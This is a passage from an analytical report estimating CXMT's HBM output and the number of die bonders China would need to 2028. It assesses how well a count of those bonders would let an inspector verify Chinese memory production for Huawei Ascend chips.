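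| Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*: CXMT only | September 2025 | about 2 |
| AI Frontiers: all Chinese makers | February 2026 | about 7 |
| Epoch AI: CXMT and XMC, worked out from its accelerator forecast | 2026 | about 1.2 |

Later news fits the two lower figures better. CXMT had aimed to start mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026. In April, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*, it was still ordering only enough materials and parts for samples, and an industry source doubted that mass production would begin that year. In September the Russian site iXBT relayed a report from the Korean newspaper Chosun that only 18 to 21% of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 was usable (*80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026)).

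CXMT may also be moving past HBM3. Wang and colleagues thought in June that it might skip to HBM3E, the next version, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Risk production is a trial run on the production line before customers have approved the part. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story citing two unnamed people, says CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months although only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. If CXMT spent most of 2026 on samples, even the figure of 1.2 million stacks may be too high.

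### From wafers to placements

CXMT does not publish the size of its HBM die. Epoch AI's reading of the 950DT implies 8-high stacks of 24 gigabytes, so each die would hold 24 gigabits. At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, a wafer has room for 417 such dies. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies on an HBM3 wafer pass testing and that 70% of the 8-high stacks made from them are good.

1. A wafer supplies 417 × 0.35 = 146 good dies, and each takes one placement.
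2. Those dies make 146 ÷ 8 = 18.2 stacks.
3. Of these, 70% work, which leaves 12.8 good stacks per wafer.

Epoch AI's forecast can be used to check the die count of 417. After its timing adjustments, only a quarter of a full year's wafers count towards 2026, or about 90,000 of the 360,000 that 30,000 a month would give. At 12.8 stacks per wafer, they would make 1.15 million stacks. CXMT's part of the 1.2 million is 1.13 million, or about 1.4 million before packaging if a fifth of the stacks are lost there, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends. The agreement is good, but Epoch AI may well have taken its yields from SemiAnalysis too, so the agreement supports the die count but is only weak evidence for the yields.

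The AI Frontiers figure of seven million good stacks is hard to reach on these numbers. It would require about 46,000 wafers a month all year, about 50% more than SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to reach in December.

The bonders' workload also depends on whether CXMT loses its dies before or after stacking. Wang and colleagues call stacking CXMT's main obstacle, but by the yields they give, CXMT loses more at the wafer stage. *80% брака* blames the joining of the dies, above all the TSVs, of which one CXMT chip may have about 3,000. If most dies passed their first tests and the stacks failed later, the bonders would have to place up to 417 dies per wafer for the same number of good stacks.

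### How many bonders that would take

A bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour and runs 75% of the time makes 6.57 million placements a year. SK hynix's and Samsung's machines average 168 to 408 good dies an hour around the clock, or 1.5 to 3.6 million a year. The table applies both bonder rates to CXMT's expected wafers, assuming each year-end wafer rate lasts twelve months.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Placements a year, millions | Bonders at 1,000 an hour | Bonders at the Korean average | Good 8-high stacks a year, millions |
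|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 9 | 2 | 3–6 | 0.8 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 53 | 8 | 15–36 | 4.6 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 96 | 15 | 27–66 | 8.4 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 175 | 27 | 49–119 | 15.3 |

XMC would add about a tenth. Stack height affects only the last column.

If every die on the wafer were good, the bonders would have to handle nearly three times as much work. At the faster rate, China would then need 23 machines at the end of 2026 and 77 in 2028. At the Korean average, it would need 140 to 340 in 2028. That range is probably too high, because the Korean machines seem to be idle much of the time for lack of wafers, and a company short of bonders would use them more fully.

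At the modelled yields, China would need 27 to 119 bonders to meet its plans to 2028. It would have to add 19 to 83 of them in the two years from the end of 2026, at most about a third of the number sold worldwide in a single year.

### The bonders reported in China

According to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025), Hanmi supplied bonders to Chinese customers in 2024, and SEMES was also seeking business there. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Chinese orders were rising as memory makers there expanded production of HBM2, the second generation of high-bandwidth memory. In May, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed a Chinese trade press claim that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping. None of these reports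 gives the number of machines.

Hanmi's revenue gives a very rough upper limit on how many of its bonders went to China. Its sales since the start of 2024, less its contracts with SK hynix, would pay for about 270 machines. Reported Micron orders account for around 100 of these, so up to 170 could have gone to China. The real number is probably far smaller, because the press is likely to have missed some Micron orders and Hanmi has other customers.

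US controls probably cover the newer machines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues describe Hanmi's HBM3 bonders as restricted, and *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the American rules of December 2024 did not exempt South Korean equipment. It adds that South Korea had no equivalent controls of its own. The analysis doesn't name bonders among the newly restricted tools, but it doesn't give the full list.

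SemiAnalysis doubts that the restriction matters much. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues call the HBM3 bonders "not that instrumental" because a producer can run older systems more slowly at little extra cost. The table supports this view for the next year or two. At half the published rate, CXMT would need 16 bonders instead of 8 at the end of 2026, and the extra eight would cost about $16 million at Hanmi's price. AI Frontiers also cites an analysis that CXMT's stock of equipment should let it make HBM through 2026 or 2027, although that analysis covers every kind of tool, not just bonders.

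Chinese-made bonders are the least certain part of the fleet. In May 2025 the Chinese trade press knew of only one domestic contender, PrecisioNext's Loong series, which was unproven in mass production and handled only a few processes, such as TC-NCF. ZDNet Korea says CXMT chose MR-MUF, while Wang and colleagues consider its choice unsettled. If ZDNet Korea is right, the Loong of 2025 may not have suited CXMT. But PrecisioNext could perhaps adapt it, because MR-MUF only requires the bonder to tack a die in place, which is easier than finishing a film joint. More than a year has passed since May 2025, and a state that expects a register of bonders would have strong reason to keep its progress quiet.

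Customs records would list HBM bonders alongside machines bought for other purposes, which makes the HBM bonders harder to count. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year, but Besi sells several kinds of machine. Hanmi was preparing to deliver 2.5D bonders to a Chinese foundry in early 2026, and Chiang's *China 2.5D packaging demand surges, supporting Korean backend equipment growth* describes Chinese demand for such packaging as running ahead of expectations.

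### What the bonders alone would have told an inspector

Suppose an inspector in late 2026 has a complete count of China's HBM bonders and no other data. The table gives the output the inspector could infer for three possible fleets making 8-high stacks. The first ceiling assumes 1,000 placements an hour without stoppages or losses. The last column uses the average output of the Korean machines.

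| Bonders in China | Ceiling, stacks a year, millions | Output at the Korean average, stacks a year, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 4–9 |
| 50 | 55 | 9–22 |
| 170 | 186 | 31–76 |

The ceiling of 55 million stacks for 50 bonders is 27 to 46 times the 1.2 to 2 million that Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026. It is correct as an upper limit, since China did make fewer stacks than that. But an inspector who took it as an estimate of China's output would have credited the country with enough memory for nearly 14 million Ascend 950DTs, when Epoch AI expects 240,000. A ceiling based on Besi's 4,000 placements an hour would be four times higher.

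The Korean average gives a plausible estimate for SK hynix, but it also does badly here, overstating Chinese output from 50 machines by a factor of 5 to 19. Chinese bonders are probably idle far more than Korean ones. At 1,000 dies an hour each, 50 bonders would need to run only 12% of the time to place every good die from 30,000 wafers a month.

The inspector also could not use the ceiling to settle the dispute over Chinese output, because a fleet of 20 bonders is consistent with both 1.2 million stacks and 7 million. To rule out the AI Frontiers figure, the inspector would have to show that China had no more than six bonders, or no more than one if each ran at 4,000 an hour.

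Wafers and yield were the limits in 2026. CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month could make at most 21 million 8-high stacks a year if every die were good and the top dies came from wafers without TSVs. That is about the maximum for 20 bonders and below the maximum for any larger fleet. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet built up the tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. CXMT could still buy advanced TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers. According to Epoch AI's summary of the controls, US restrictions cover Lam Research's via etchers but not Tokyo Electron's.

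Even the wafer limit is more than ten times the likely output, mostly because of low yield and the slow start. If CXMT matched the 70% yield reported for SK hynix, the same 30,000 wafers a month would give 13 million good stacks a year instead of 4.6 million. An inspector counting machines would see no change, because the existing bonders have enough spare time to place the extra dies. The machines' logs would record the additional work.

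The bonder count could become the tighter limit from 2028 if foreign makers had stopped selling and Chinese machines didn't work. Twenty machines, each making 6.57 million placements a year, could handle the wafers SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 but only three-quarters of those expected in 2028, so a fleet of that size would hold CXMT back from then on. A fleet of 50 would not, unless CXMT's wafer yields had roughly doubled by then. It is therefore worth knowing whether China has 20 or 50 bonders, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine which.

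An inspector could also set the ceiling far too low by visiting only CXMT's memory plant, which might have few bonders or none because CXMT works with outside packaging companies. Wang and colleagues place two of them, Peyton and Xinfeng, so close to CXMT's Hefei plant that only a street or a wall separates them from it. Xinfeng gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Tongfu, a larger packaging company, has worked closely with CXMT on HBM, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say that it and a rival, JCET, are building capacity for stacking. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, writes that JCET has a design for packaging HBM3E but lacks the means to manufacture it.

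Counting all of those machines would still leave out most of the HBM that Huawei uses in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 430,000 Ascend 910Cs that year with stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks, and another 80,000 950DTs with smuggled ones, though it calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. At eight stacks per 910C and four per 950DT, that is about 3.8 million stacks, all of them bonded in other countries. Huawei would get about a quarter as many from Chinese lines.
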